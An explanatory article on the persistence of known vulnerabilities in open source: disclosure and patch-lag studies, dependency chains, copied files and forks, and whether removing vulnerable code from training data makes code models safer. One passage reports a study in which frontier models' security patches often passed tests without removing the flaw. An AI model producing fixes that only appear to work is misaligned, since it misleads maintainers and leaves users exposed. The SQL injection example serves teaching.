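# Known-vulnerable code in open source: how long it persists, and whether removing it from training data makes code models write safer code

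## Vulnerabilities, fixes, copies and code models: the background

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and build on. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. When someone finds one in an open-source project, the maintainers (the people who look after the project) normally publish a corrected version. But the flawed version stays in circulation because other projects have included it, copied parts of it or started their own variants from it, and some of them never adopt the fix.

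Public code is also training material for code models, the AI systems behind tools such as GitHub Copilot that write and complete programs. Models trained on flawed files may suggest flawed code, and the obvious remedy is to delete those files before training. Whether that works depends a good deal on whether the deletion removes only specific files with known flaws or also a careless way of writing code that thousands of programmers share. A small invented example shows the difference and introduces most of the terms.

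### One flaw, from its writing to its repair

Suppose that a Python package called larderlist keeps track of kitchen stores. On 4 March 2019 a contributor adds a function that looks up a user's items by name:

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

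SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and this function builds its query by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed. For `flour` that works. But if a user called ann types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database runs this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'ann' AND name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition holds for every row and ann receives everybody's stores. The example comes from *CWE-89*, the SQL injection entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. On some databases, a more harmful input can also delete the data.

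Nobody notices for almost four years. On 10 January 2023 a security researcher discovers the flaw and tells the maintainers privately. On 20 January one of them commits a fix. (A commit is a recorded change in git, the system in which most open-source projects keep their history.) The last two statements of the function become:

```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?"
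    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database now receives the command and the values separately, so nothing a user types can turn into SQL. *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial* (Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti, 2022) added the same advice to Python's documentation.

The fix has not reached most users yet, because they install numbered releases rather than the latest commit. Version 2.3.1, the first release with the fix, comes out on 3 February. On 24 February the flaw is added to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where each has its own number. The affected older releases and the old contents of the file are now *known-vulnerable versions*, meaning versions that a published fix has replaced.

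Larderlist has three users. A food bank runs a bot that installs new releases, so it has 2.3.1 by 6 February. A catering firm installs it on 24 May during a routine upgrade, and a school canteen never updates.

So how long did the flaw persist? For the catering firm alone, the dates give all of these answers:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Discovery | 1,408 |
| Discovery | Fix commit | 10 |
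| Fix commit | Fixed release | 14 |
| Fixed release | Disclosure (the CVE entry) | 21 |
| Disclosure | Adoption | 89 |
| Fixed release | Adoption | 110 |
| Introduction | Adoption | 1,542 |

The 110 days are the firm's *patch lag*, the time between a fix becoming available and a project using it. The food bank adopted the fix 18 days before disclosure, so its delay counted from disclosure is minus 18 days. The canteen has no adoption date, so any average of adoption delays leaves out the worst of the three cases.

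Real vulnerabilities show the same spread. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 94 cases chosen because at least a year had passed between the first trace of the problem and its publication. The median time to a patch was 9 days, and the median time to disclosure was 619 days. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measures from a much earlier point, the first vulnerable release, to the first fixed release, and its averages range from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. For Java packages in the Maven ecosystem, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, found a median of 85.6 days from fixed release to adoption. They could date only 1,677 adoptions, out of 44,450 pairings of a CVE with a project that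 depended on the vulnerable code.

As with Larderlist, the fixed release usually comes before the public entry. Hasan and colleagues found this order for about 82% of CVEs, and *Original Sin of npm* (2026) gives a similar figure of 83.1% for JavaScript packages. Security guidelines recommend that finders report flaws privately and that publication wait for the fix. In the remaining cases, the public, including attackers, can read about a flaw while users have no fix to install.

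Each date depends on how a study defines it. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) uses "disclosure" for when the maintainers hear of the problem, while Hasan and colleagues use it for the day the entry appears in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue built on the CVE list. From here on, disclosure means publication. Almost a quarter of the CVEs in the Maven data needed several commits to fix. For those, the fix date is the date of the earliest commit, but the release date is that of the first release containing all the commits, so part of the apparent wait for a release is time spent finishing the fix.

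### Dependencies, copies and forks

The food bank, the caterer and the canteen all use larderlist through a *declared dependency*. Each project has a file that names the package and the versions the project accepts, and a program called a package manager fetches it. Larderlist is *upstream* of the three projects, and they are *downstream* of it. The canteen may be slow to update, but because its dependency is recorded, a scanner can compare the declared version with the CVE list and flag a known vulnerability.

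A programmer may also copy larderlist's `search.py` into another project. As He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) explain in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, a package manager keeps track of where code came from, whether anyone still maintains it, which known flaws it has and what its licence permits, but a copied file comes with none of this information. Nothing prompts the new owner to update the file. If the flaw remains in such a copy after it has been fixed upstream, it is called an *orphan vulnerability*. One flaw in a copy of zlib, a widely used compression library, stayed in the project PointCloudLibrary for nearly nine years. Copying is also common. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) reports that 80% of open-source projects have reused other projects' files at least once.

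A *fork* is a copy of a whole repository, including its history, that then develops separately. Suppose somebody forked larderlist in 2021 to add barcode scanning. The shared history makes it technically easy to pull in the upstream fix, at least until the two versions differ too much, but somebody working on the fork has to notice the fix and apply it.

Git makes exact copies easy to trace. It stores the contents of each file version as a *blob* and identifies the blob by a hash, a short code computed from those contents. Identical copies therefore have the same hash in every repository, and changing a single character produces a different hash. A commit that fixes a file replaces the old blob with a new one, so a researcher can search every public repository for the old blob. The search misses a copy of `search.py` if the person who copied it also renamed a variable.

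### What a code model learns from

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) describes code models as another way code moves between projects, similar to copying except that the code's origin is lost. The comparison is a useful warning, but a model does not usually copy files, and how it learns affects what deleting vulnerable code from the training data can achieve.

In *pretraining*, a model's first training on a very large body of text, a program cuts source files into tokens (short chunks, often a word or part of one) and has the model predict each token from those before it. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which for each token is

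loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

The loss is about 1.6 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 if it gave it 0.9. Many models are also trained to fill in a missing middle from the text on both sides. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) notes that this was the training objective of StarCoder2, an open family of code models.

In larderlist's flawed file, `AND name = ` is followed by a quotation mark and a joined-in variable, and in the fixed file by a question mark. The loss trains the model to favour whichever continuation is more common in similar contexts, whether or not it is safe.

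The files come from *snapshots*, the state of each repository at the moment of collection. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, built their dataset from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves public source code. They used the most recently crawled version of every GitHub repository and took only the latest commit on the main branch. The dataset would therefore include larderlist's flawed function if the archive last visited in autumn 2022, and the fixed one if it last visited in spring 2023. Unpatched copies and forks would be included with the flaw either way, unless they were dropped in *deduplication*, the removal of identical or very similar files. A snapshot has no label for files that were fixed later, and Jahanshahi and Mockus found known-vulnerable files in The Stack v2.

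As a partial exception, Lozhkov and colleagues also included discussions of bugs and pull requests (proposed changes together with their reviews), so some fixes in the training data are identified as fixes. But these discussions don't mark the same flawed code in other repositories.

A model's *exposure* to a piece of code is how often, if at all, that code appeared in its training data. Copies of the code raise exposure, and so do repeated passes over the data. StarCoder2's training made up to five passes.

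After pretraining comes *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Further training often follows. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a current example, the model behind Copilot's inline suggestions. The model first learns to reproduce example edits through supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it generates its own edits, another language model grades each one as pass or fail, and training makes edits like those that passed more likely. Either stage can weaken or strengthen a tendency the model acquired in pretraining, depending on what the examples contain and which edits the grader passes.

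### The version and the pattern

The flaw in `find_items` comes from joining user input into a query, which other programmers have done too. An *insecure pattern* is a recurring way of writing code that creates a weakness, whether or not a particular instance has a CVE number.

The two public lists reflect this split, with CWE covering weaknesses and CVE covering vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product. One CWE entry can therefore underlie many CVEs. The CWE list grew out of an early project that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 types, as MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* recounts. SQL injection is an old type that is still common, ranking second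 in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). In 2008 attackers broke into a large number of web servers with a single injection string, which worked against many different programs because they contained the same mistake, even if they had no files in common.

Suppose that a training set contains 41 exact copies of larderlist's flawed `search.py` and 5,000 unrelated Python files that also join user input into queries. (These numbers are invented too.) A filter that looks for the known blob removes all 41 copies but leaves more than 99% of the examples of the pattern. A model trained on the filtered set would probably be almost as likely as before to complete a half-written query by joining in a variable. Deleting the flawed version therefore doesn't necessarily remove the pattern, though the result could well be different with 41,000 copies and 5,000 other files.

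Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that many vulnerabilities do not fit simple patterns. If larderlist had forgotten a permission check specific to its own account system, the flaw would not match any recurring line of code, and the fixing commit might be the only practical way to find it. Deleting the vulnerable version from the training data could stop a model from reproducing that code without visibly changing anything else it writes.

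Vulnerable patterns are harder to identify than vulnerable versions. Researchers mostly look for them with a *static analyser*, a program such as Semgrep or Bandit that searches source code for suspect constructs without running it. It can flag an SQL query built by joining strings, even in a file where nobody has reported a vulnerability. It may also flag such a query when the inserted value comes from a fixed list inside the program, which an attacker can't change.

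"Does removing vulnerable code make models write safer code?" is therefore too loose to test without specifying the comparison, the training stage and the measurement. A model trained on less data may differ because it had less data, so it should be compared with a model that lost the same amount of ordinary code, or one that received the fixed versions in place of the flawed ones. The stage matters because cleaning a fine-tuning set does not remove vulnerable code the model saw in pretraining. The measurement could be how often the model reproduces a particular known-vulnerable file, how often an analyser flags its output, or how often an attack on that output succeeds, and these measures may well give different results.

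The exact question concerns two models that differ only in whether a specified kind of flawed code was present at a specified stage of training. Given the same programming tasks, how often does each write code that an attacker could exploit, and how often does each write code that works?

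## How long fixes take to be written and to reach dependent projects

Larderlist's flaw went unnoticed for 1,408 days, its maintainers fixed it in ten days, and the catering firm installed the fixed release 110 days after it came out. Measurements of real projects show roughly the same proportions. Flaws tend to go unnoticed for years, maintainers often fix a known flaw within weeks, and the fix then takes months to reach dependent projects.

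### How long flaws go unnoticed

To measure this, a researcher has to work out when a flaw entered the code, which nobody recorded at the time. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The simplest method is to run `blame` on the lines that the fix removed or altered and take the most recent date. That date is often too late. If someone had renamed a variable in larderlist's query in 2021, the method would date the flaw to 2021 instead of 2019.

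Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested the method on 1,171 CVEs in the Linux kernel, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. For these, people had already traced the commit that introduced the flaw. The method fell short of the true average lifetime by 347 days. Their own method looks at more lines, including those around newly added code, and takes a weighted average of the dates:

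estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here d is the date of a commit and b is the number of times `blame` points to it. On the same CVEs, this version overestimated by 117 days on average. The errors in its individual estimates still have a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the researchers rely only on averages over 20 or more flaws.

Across 11 large C and C++ projects, the estimated mean lifetime of a vulnerability was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078. The mean was 758 days for Chromium, 2,602 for the encryption library OpenSSL, and 3,169 for the network tool tcpdump. A lifetime ends with the last commit of the fix, so it includes both the time before discovery and the time spent writing the fix.

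The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of being found and fixed on any given day, regardless of its age. The median of an exponential distribution is the mean times ln 2, which here would be 1,041 days, close to the measured 1,078. If so, a flaw that has survived for four years has the same expected remaining lifetime as one written last week.

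These figures include only flaws that somebody has found, and no statistical method can add the rest. The age of a project also matters, since a two-year-old package cannot contain a four-year-old flaw. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* reports that average lifetimes rose over the years as the code got older. *Open Source, Open Threats?* covers eight package managers, including those for Python, Rust and Go. It reports that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities grew by 85% (95% in another passage) over a study period that began in 2017, and suggests that security may be declining. Some of that growth could come from packages getting older.

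GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) gives a similar figure for packages in six ecosystems. A vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years, and a fixed release followed 4.4 weeks later. GitHub warns that the 218-week figure is probably too high, because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected even though nobody has checked when the flaw appeared.

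### Counting the flaws that are still open

The 4.4-week average leaves out every flaw that has no fix yet, just as an average of adoption delays leaves out projects that haven't adopted the fix. Survival analysis accounts for these missing cases. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose a researcher tracks six flaws from the day each is reported. Maintainers fix four of them, after 5, 12, 40 and 100 days. When the study ends, the other two have been open for 30 and 200 days. The median of the four known fix times is 26 days, but the two open flaws are also informative, because their fix times must exceed 30 and 200 days. Statisticians call such cases *right-censored*.

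The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses the open cases for as long as the researcher was able to watch them. It estimates S(t), the share of flaws still open after t days, as a product over all the days up to t on which a fix arrived:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

On each such day, dᵢ is the number of flaws fixed and nᵢ is the number that were open and under observation just before. The calculation for the six flaws follows.

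| Day | Open and observed (n) | Fixed (d) | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.22 |

Between day 12 and day 40, n falls from 4 to 3 without a fix, because the flaw observed for only 30 days drops out. The curve first reaches one half or less on day 40, so the estimated median is 40 days instead of 26. The method assumes that a flaw that drops out was as likely to be fixed later as those that remain. This is reasonable if the flaw dropped out because the study ended, but much less so if its maintainers had abandoned the project.

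*Original Sin of npm* applies the method to 1,515 vulnerabilities in the dependency networks of about a million JavaScript packages. Half had a fix within 59 months of the first affected release, and half had a public entry within 71 months. For the median vulnerability, the fix came only 19 days before publication. This is much shorter than the 12 months between the two medians because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. A fix came before publication for 83% of the vulnerabilities and afterwards for 9.7%, while 7.1% still had none. Severity made almost no difference to how long a fix took.

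*On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger unfixed share than the 2026 npm study. Of 2,786 vulnerabilities in JavaScript and Ruby packages, taken from the database of the security company Snyk, 42% had no known fix. The difference seems to come mostly from what each study counted. The 2026 study includes only vulnerabilities in the dependencies of its sampled packages, while about 60% of the vulnerable npm packages in the 2021 study had no dependents. The 2021 data also contained more than 400 deliberately malicious packages, which registries usually delete instead of repairing. When Zerouali and colleagues kept only recent, non-malicious flaws in packages with recent updates, the unfixed share fell to 18% for npm and 6% for RubyGems. In that set, the median time from first affected release to fix was 55 months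 for npm, close to the 2026 study's 59, and 94 months for RubyGems.

Fix times look far shorter when measured from the date maintainers learn of the problem. Of the vulnerabilities with a known fix, 38.9% had one within a day of the disclosure date in Snyk's records, and 56.3% within a week. That date can be earlier than publication, because Snyk normally tells maintainers privately and gives them 90 days before publishing. In npm, 17.8% of the fixes took longer than 90 days, and in RubyGems 10%. These percentages exclude vulnerabilities that were still unfixed and include the malicious packages, so they probably make maintainers look somewhat faster than they were.

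Python packages did worse in an older study by Alfadel and colleagues, which Sridharkumar and colleagues cite. Of 1,396 vulnerability reports for packages on PyPI, the Python package index, 40.86% described flaws that were fixed only after they became public.

### Why maintainers delay

Sridharkumar and colleagues examined the causes of delay in 94 cases sampled from 3,228 long-delayed CVEs, which made up 15.4% of the CVEs with a trace on GitHub before publication. They spent about three hours per case reading the discussions around it, and sorted the causes into eight groups. One case could have several causes.

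The most common kind of delay by far, with 65 cases, was a late entry in the National Vulnerability Database. The maintainers had already fixed the code, but the public entry appeared months or years later, usually without explanation. This delay hurts users because attackers can study the fix in the public history while users have no particular reason to install it.

In 27 cases, maintainers underestimated the problem or put other work first. The maintainers of Glances, a system monitoring tool, received a report of a flaw in February 2017, scheduled a fix for version 2.9, and then postponed it from release to release until July 2021. Another 16 cases involved projects with little or no activity. In ten cases, the fix did not work properly at first. The maintainers of ftp-srv, a file server, responded within two days in July 2019, but in December 2020 a contributor showed that the attack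 still worked.

Disagreement about the right solution held up eight fixes. Shortage of time or people held up four, including one in python-tuf, a security framework, whose manager asked whether an intern could write the missing tests. In two cases nobody on the project knew enough about security. A maintainer of the online editor Etherpad openly asked for expert help, and the patch came 17 months after the report. (The eighth group, with seven cases, is for delays that nobody could explain.)

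The nine-day median time to a patch in this sample also excludes the worst cases, the 22 of 94 that had no traceable patch.

Developers may also take time to release a finished fix. The developers of socket.io, a JavaScript library for network communication, merged a security fix on 27 April 2012 but did not include it in a numbered release until 25 July, 89 days later.

### The 2026 backlog of AI-found flaws

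If flaws persist mostly because nobody has found them, better discovery should get them fixed sooner, and discovery got much better in 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, on which language models went from solving under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners in industry and open source access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger.

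Fixes have not kept up with findings. The security firm VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the Glasswing total had reached 37,966 findings by November, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck counted almost 12,000 new findings and just 15 new fixes since September. Poireault (2026) also reported the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

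Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so the fix rate of 0.6% (217 fixes) is a poor measure of how maintainers respond. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand, and it called human validation the bottleneck. The 7,349 public entries are a better basis for measuring the response. Of these, 217 had been fixed, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left about 5,060 still open.

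More than half of the entries open in November must also have been in the ledger for about two months or less. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 2,736 entries there in early September, 202 of them fixed and 2,096 reported to maintainers. The newer open entries are right-censored after a short observation time, so it is too early to call them neglected.

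Even so, 15 fixes in two months is very few when more than 2,000 reports were already waiting, especially compared with the npm and RubyGems data, where 56.3% of fixes arrived within a week. The count may be low partly because Anthropic published the ledger in May and did not update it until around the start of September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of it holds and some rests on a reading the figures do not support. The ledger also omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

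Each report also takes a maintainer time to check, whether or not it is right. VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects leaves more of this checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

AI could also write the fixes, but the results of a detailed 2026 test are discouraging. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complicated vulnerabilities under varying instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour unchanged, and both models had low success rates. Patches often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or passed the tests without removing the cause.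 Six difficult cases don't show how well models write ordinary ten-line fixes, and both models have since been superseded. But a skilled person still has to catch patches that pass the tests and leave the flaw in place, and fixes in the backlog are already held up for lack of skilled people.

### How a fix travels through a package manager

Whether a project receives a fixed release depends on version numbers. Many package managers encourage *semantic versioning*, in which a version number has three parts, such as 2.3.1. Maintainers raise the last number (patch) for compatible bug fixes, the middle one (minor) for compatible additions, and the first (major) for changes that may break programs using the package.

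A project usually accepts a range of versions for each dependency. In npm, `^1.2.3` accepts versions from 1.2.3 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, while `~1.2.3` stops before 1.3.0 and so accepts only new patch releases. The package manager installs the newest version in the range.

Many projects also keep a *lock file*, which lists the exact versions the package manager last selected. Later installations use those versions, so the program behaves the same on every machine, but they don't include newer releases, even security fixes, until somebody updates the file.

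Packages have dependencies of their own, which are *indirect dependencies* of the project that installs them. Among the active public repositories that GitHub examined, the median JavaScript project declared 10 packages directly, and the median JavaScript project with a lock file had 683 dependencies in total. The median total for Python was 19.

Suppose, then, that a hospital kitchen has a menu application that uses a package called menuplan. Menuplan uses another package, stockcount, and stockcount uses larderlist. On 3 February 2023, when larderlist 2.3.1 comes out with the fix, the chain looks like this:

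| Project | Accepts | Version in the hospital's lock file |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital application | menuplan from 3.0, below 4.0 | menuplan 3.0.4 |
| menuplan 3.0.4 | stockcount from 1.4, below 1.5 | stockcount 1.4.2 |
| stockcount 1.4.2 | larderlist from 2.2, below 2.3 | larderlist 2.2.6 |

The fixed release lies outside stockcount's range. The hospital's developers can't solve this by asking for larderlist 2.3.1 themselves, because pip, Python's usual package manager, will report a conflict with stockcount's requirement. (npm does let an application override such a range, at the risk of breaking the package in between.)

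The hospital therefore has to wait for both stockcount and menuplan to update. On 20 March stockcount's maintainers, having tested their package with the new larderlist, publish version 1.5.0, which accepts it. Menuplan does not accept stockcount 1.5.0 until its own maintainers publish version 3.1.0 on 1 June. The hospital's range allows menuplan 3.1.0, but its lock file still specifies 3.0.4. On 28 June a developer refreshes the lock file, and the hospital gets larderlist 2.3.1. The total delay is 145 days, of which 45 were spent waiting for stockcount, 73 for menuplan and 27 for the hospital's own refresh.

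Larderlist's maintainers could have prevented most of this by also releasing the fix as 2.2.7. Stockcount's existing version range would have accepted that release, so the hospital would only have had to refresh its lock file. A wider range in stockcount would have had the same effect.

During those 145 days, the hospital's repository contained only larderlist's name and version number, not its code. If a developer had copied the file into the repository, the flawed code would have been there, and no package manager would have tracked it. Slow updating through a package manager therefore matters a great deal for the hospital's security, but it adds little flawed code to the public repositories that code models learn from.

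### How long dependent projects take

About two thirds of fixes come in patch releases, the kind that reach dependent projects most easily. Zerouali and colleagues found 65% of fixes in patch releases, 22.2% in minor releases and 12.8% in major ones. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2021) examined 231 npm fixes by hand and found almost the same share in patch releases, 64.5%. But developers who want a fix usually have to accept unrelated changes with it. The median fix was 10 lines long, while the median release changed 219 lines. In more than nine out of ten releases, at least 85% of the commits had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

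Chinthanet and colleagues then followed 1,290 fixing releases through a network of about 1.55 million npm releases. They examined packages that depended directly on a vulnerable one and had reacted to the fix. When the fix came as a patch release, only 21% of these dependents could adopt it through a patch update, and about 20% removed the dependency altogether. Another 37% had to move up a minor version and 22% a major version because they had been using an older line of the package, which limits how much a quick fix upstream can help.

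They also measured the delay at each step, or hop, away from the vulnerable package. For fixes on a package's newest line of versions, the median was 164 days for direct dependents, 157 at the second hop, 130 at the third and 112 beyond that. Each figure covers one hop only, so a fix could easily take more than a year to get through a chain as long as the hospital's. The median for direct dependents was 91 days for high-severity flaws, 194 for medium and 123 for low, so urgency can't fully explain the delays.

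The study counts only dependents that eventually adopted the fix. A survival curve that also included dependents that had not updated would give longer times.

A few packages that are slow to fix vulnerabilities can affect a large part of an ecosystem. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases in Maven Central, the main repository of Java packages. Only 1% had a known vulnerability in their own code, but another 46.8% had one somewhere among their dependencies. The average package with a vulnerability of its own had almost 18,000 releases depending on it directly and about 143,000 at the next level. The problem is similarly concentrated in npm, where Zerouali and colleagues found that 50 packages accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities among dependencies.

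Across npm as a whole, Zerouali and colleagues found that 42.1% of packages with dependencies had at least one vulnerable dependency in January 2020. *Original Sin of npm*, a later study, reports 21.6%, but it also counts packages without dependencies. Excluding those raises its figure to about 35%. The remaining difference might be progress, or it might come from the sampling and the different vulnerability databases.

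### Wider ranges and automatic updates

Some of the delay is avoidable. Zerouali and colleagues found that 40% of the dependency vulnerabilities in packages, and 33% of those in GitHub projects, already had a fix within the same major version, where an update should not break anything. They also found that the number of vulnerable dependencies per npm package rose until 2014, when npm made the wider caret range (`^`) its default in place of the tilde (`~`), and then began to fall. The new default may explain the fall, but newer packages also depend on newer versions, in which people have had less time to find flaws.

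But a version range that lets in fixes automatically also lets in malicious releases. In September 2018 the npm package event-stream, which had about two million downloads a week, added a dependency that stole bitcoin. The malicious code spread with those downloads until its removal in November. A project with a lock file from before September would have been safe. General advice is hard to give because waiting a little before accepting new releases protects against sabotage but delays fixes.

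A compromise is to have a program propose each update and a person approve it. GitHub's Dependabot sends an alert when a repository depends on a known-vulnerable version, and can open a pull request that updates the dependency to the fixed version. In GitHub's data from 2019 and 2020, repositories that received such pull requests patched in 33 days, 13 days sooner than those that did not. The comparison was not an experiment, and teams that turn on automatic updates are probably already more attentive, so the tool may save less than 13 days.

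Most projects did not act on alerts alone. Developers resolved about 20% of alerts within a day but only about 30% within a month. These times are counted from the alert, which typically went out ten weeks after the fix.

Teams have understandable reasons to delay updates. GitHub notes that they may be unable to interrupt a running service, have too many updates to handle at once, or depend on an old platform that doesn't support the new version. Ul Haq and colleagues, citing Kula and colleagues, also mention the fear that an update will break something. The number of alerts probably adds to the delay. In 2020, a single flaw in lodash, a very common JavaScript package, set off more than five million alerts.

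Many of those alerts may have concerned code that never ran. If the hospital's application installed larderlist 2.2.6 but never called `find_items`, an attacker could not reach the flaw. Almost all the adoption figures come from comparing version numbers, which cannot show whether an application uses the vulnerable code. Zerouali and colleagues describe two smaller studies that examined how dependencies were used. In one, of 200 Java libraries, 20% of the dependencies with a known vulnerability were not part of the deployed software. In the other, of 60 JavaScript packages, many projects with an outdated dependency did not use the vulnerable function. The 46.8% of Maven releases with a vulnerable dependency therefore need checking, but an attacker could probably exploit considerably fewer of them.

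## Copied files and forks that never receive the fix

If a developer at the hospital had copied larderlist's `search.py` into the menu application in 2021, Dependabot would not have sent an alert about the fix, because the repository would not declare larderlist as a dependency. Somebody would have to remember where the file came from and check larderlist for fixes.

*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021), an early attempt to find such copies, argued that for this reason their owners are unlikely to hear of a flaw. Often the owners couldn't trace the file even if they wanted to. In a sample of 690,500 copying events, He and colleagues found a record of the files' origin in only 4.3% and of the version in 2%. These are low estimates, because the search covered only part of each file. Developers who copied a whole library into their project (*vendoring*) recorded its origin about 10% of the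 time.

Many copies are also out of date from the start. In the median copying event, the newest file was already 155 days old when it was copied, and in 38.5% of events it was more than a year old. A developer can therefore copy a flaw that the original project has already fixed.

Some developers have a good reason to copy libraries. Among vendored libraries with a stated reason, about 70% were copied because the original project was broken, slow or unresponsive, and only 11% to keep a copy at hand. A developer who has changed the copy can't replace it with the next release without losing those changes.

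Wyss and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found 6,292 npm packages that contained a copy of another package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that npm's audit command could not detect.

### Tracing four vulnerabilities

Finding copies in every public project requires an index of public code. World of Code is a research collection of version-control data from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts. It takes the hash of a blob and returns the commits that contain that blob and the projects that contain those commits. Jahanshahi and Mockus report that a later edition held more than 26 billion blobs.

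Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, used the collection to follow four vulnerabilities. Two were in the encryption library OpenSSL, one was in the image library libpng, and one was in a Go package for xz compression. For each, the researchers listed the flawed and the fixed versions of a file and checked which version each project had now. Their counts for the C libraries were:

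| Vulnerability | Fixed upstream | Projects with a flawed version | With a known fixed version | With some other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (OpenSSL) | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| CVE-2021-3449 (OpenSSL) | 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |
| CVE-2017-12652 (libpng) | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |

Heartbleed exposed protected data on many servers, and its fame probably helped get copies of the flawed code fixed. Of the 121 projects that still had the flaw, 113 had been inactive since before the fix. The libpng flaw got much less attention, and more than three years after its fix, over 63,000 projects still had the flawed file in their current version.

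More than 458 libpng copies were repaired, though. The researchers checked ten of the 20,274 projects with some other version of the file, and eight had fixed the flaw. Another 28,376 projects had deleted the file.

Forks also inflate these counts. When the researchers counted each project and its forks as one, the number of projects with the newer OpenSSL flaw fell from 1,614 to 132. Of those, 64 had a commit from the past 18 months and ten had more than a thousand stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

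Dependabot flagged none of the libpng copies in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. It had flagged other problems in several of the same projects, so it was switched on there but could not detect the copied library.

### Three million copies

In *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the exercise for 3,615 vulnerabilities. They started from CVEfixes, a dataset that links CVEs to the commits that fixed them, and kept the CVEs whose fix changed a single source file.

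For each file, they made two lists of blobs. The "bad" list had every version from before the fix, and the "good" list had the fixed version and all later versions. They then searched World of Code, which by then covered 173 million repositories, for projects that had ever contained a bad blob. If a good blob later appeared in the project, they counted the copy as fixed. If the file had changed to a version on neither list, they counted it as unknown.

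Other projects had copied 3,014 of the 3,615 files, or 83%. The copies came to 3,044,644 files in about 719,000 projects. Of these files, 94.4% never changed after the copying, 3.3% gave way to a fixed version, and 2.3% changed in some other way. (The paper's discussion and conclusion misprint the 3.3% as 1.3%, as does its abstract. The underlying count is 100,889 files, which is 3.3%.)

The number of copies per copied file varied widely. The mean was 1,010, but 305 files had only one copy and 380 had more than a thousand.

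C files made up 64% of the copies. Package managers are less common in C and C++ than in newer languages, and copying a library into the project is a normal way to use it. Across all languages, 95.4% of the copies shared directory paths with the original, which suggests that people mostly copied entire libraries.

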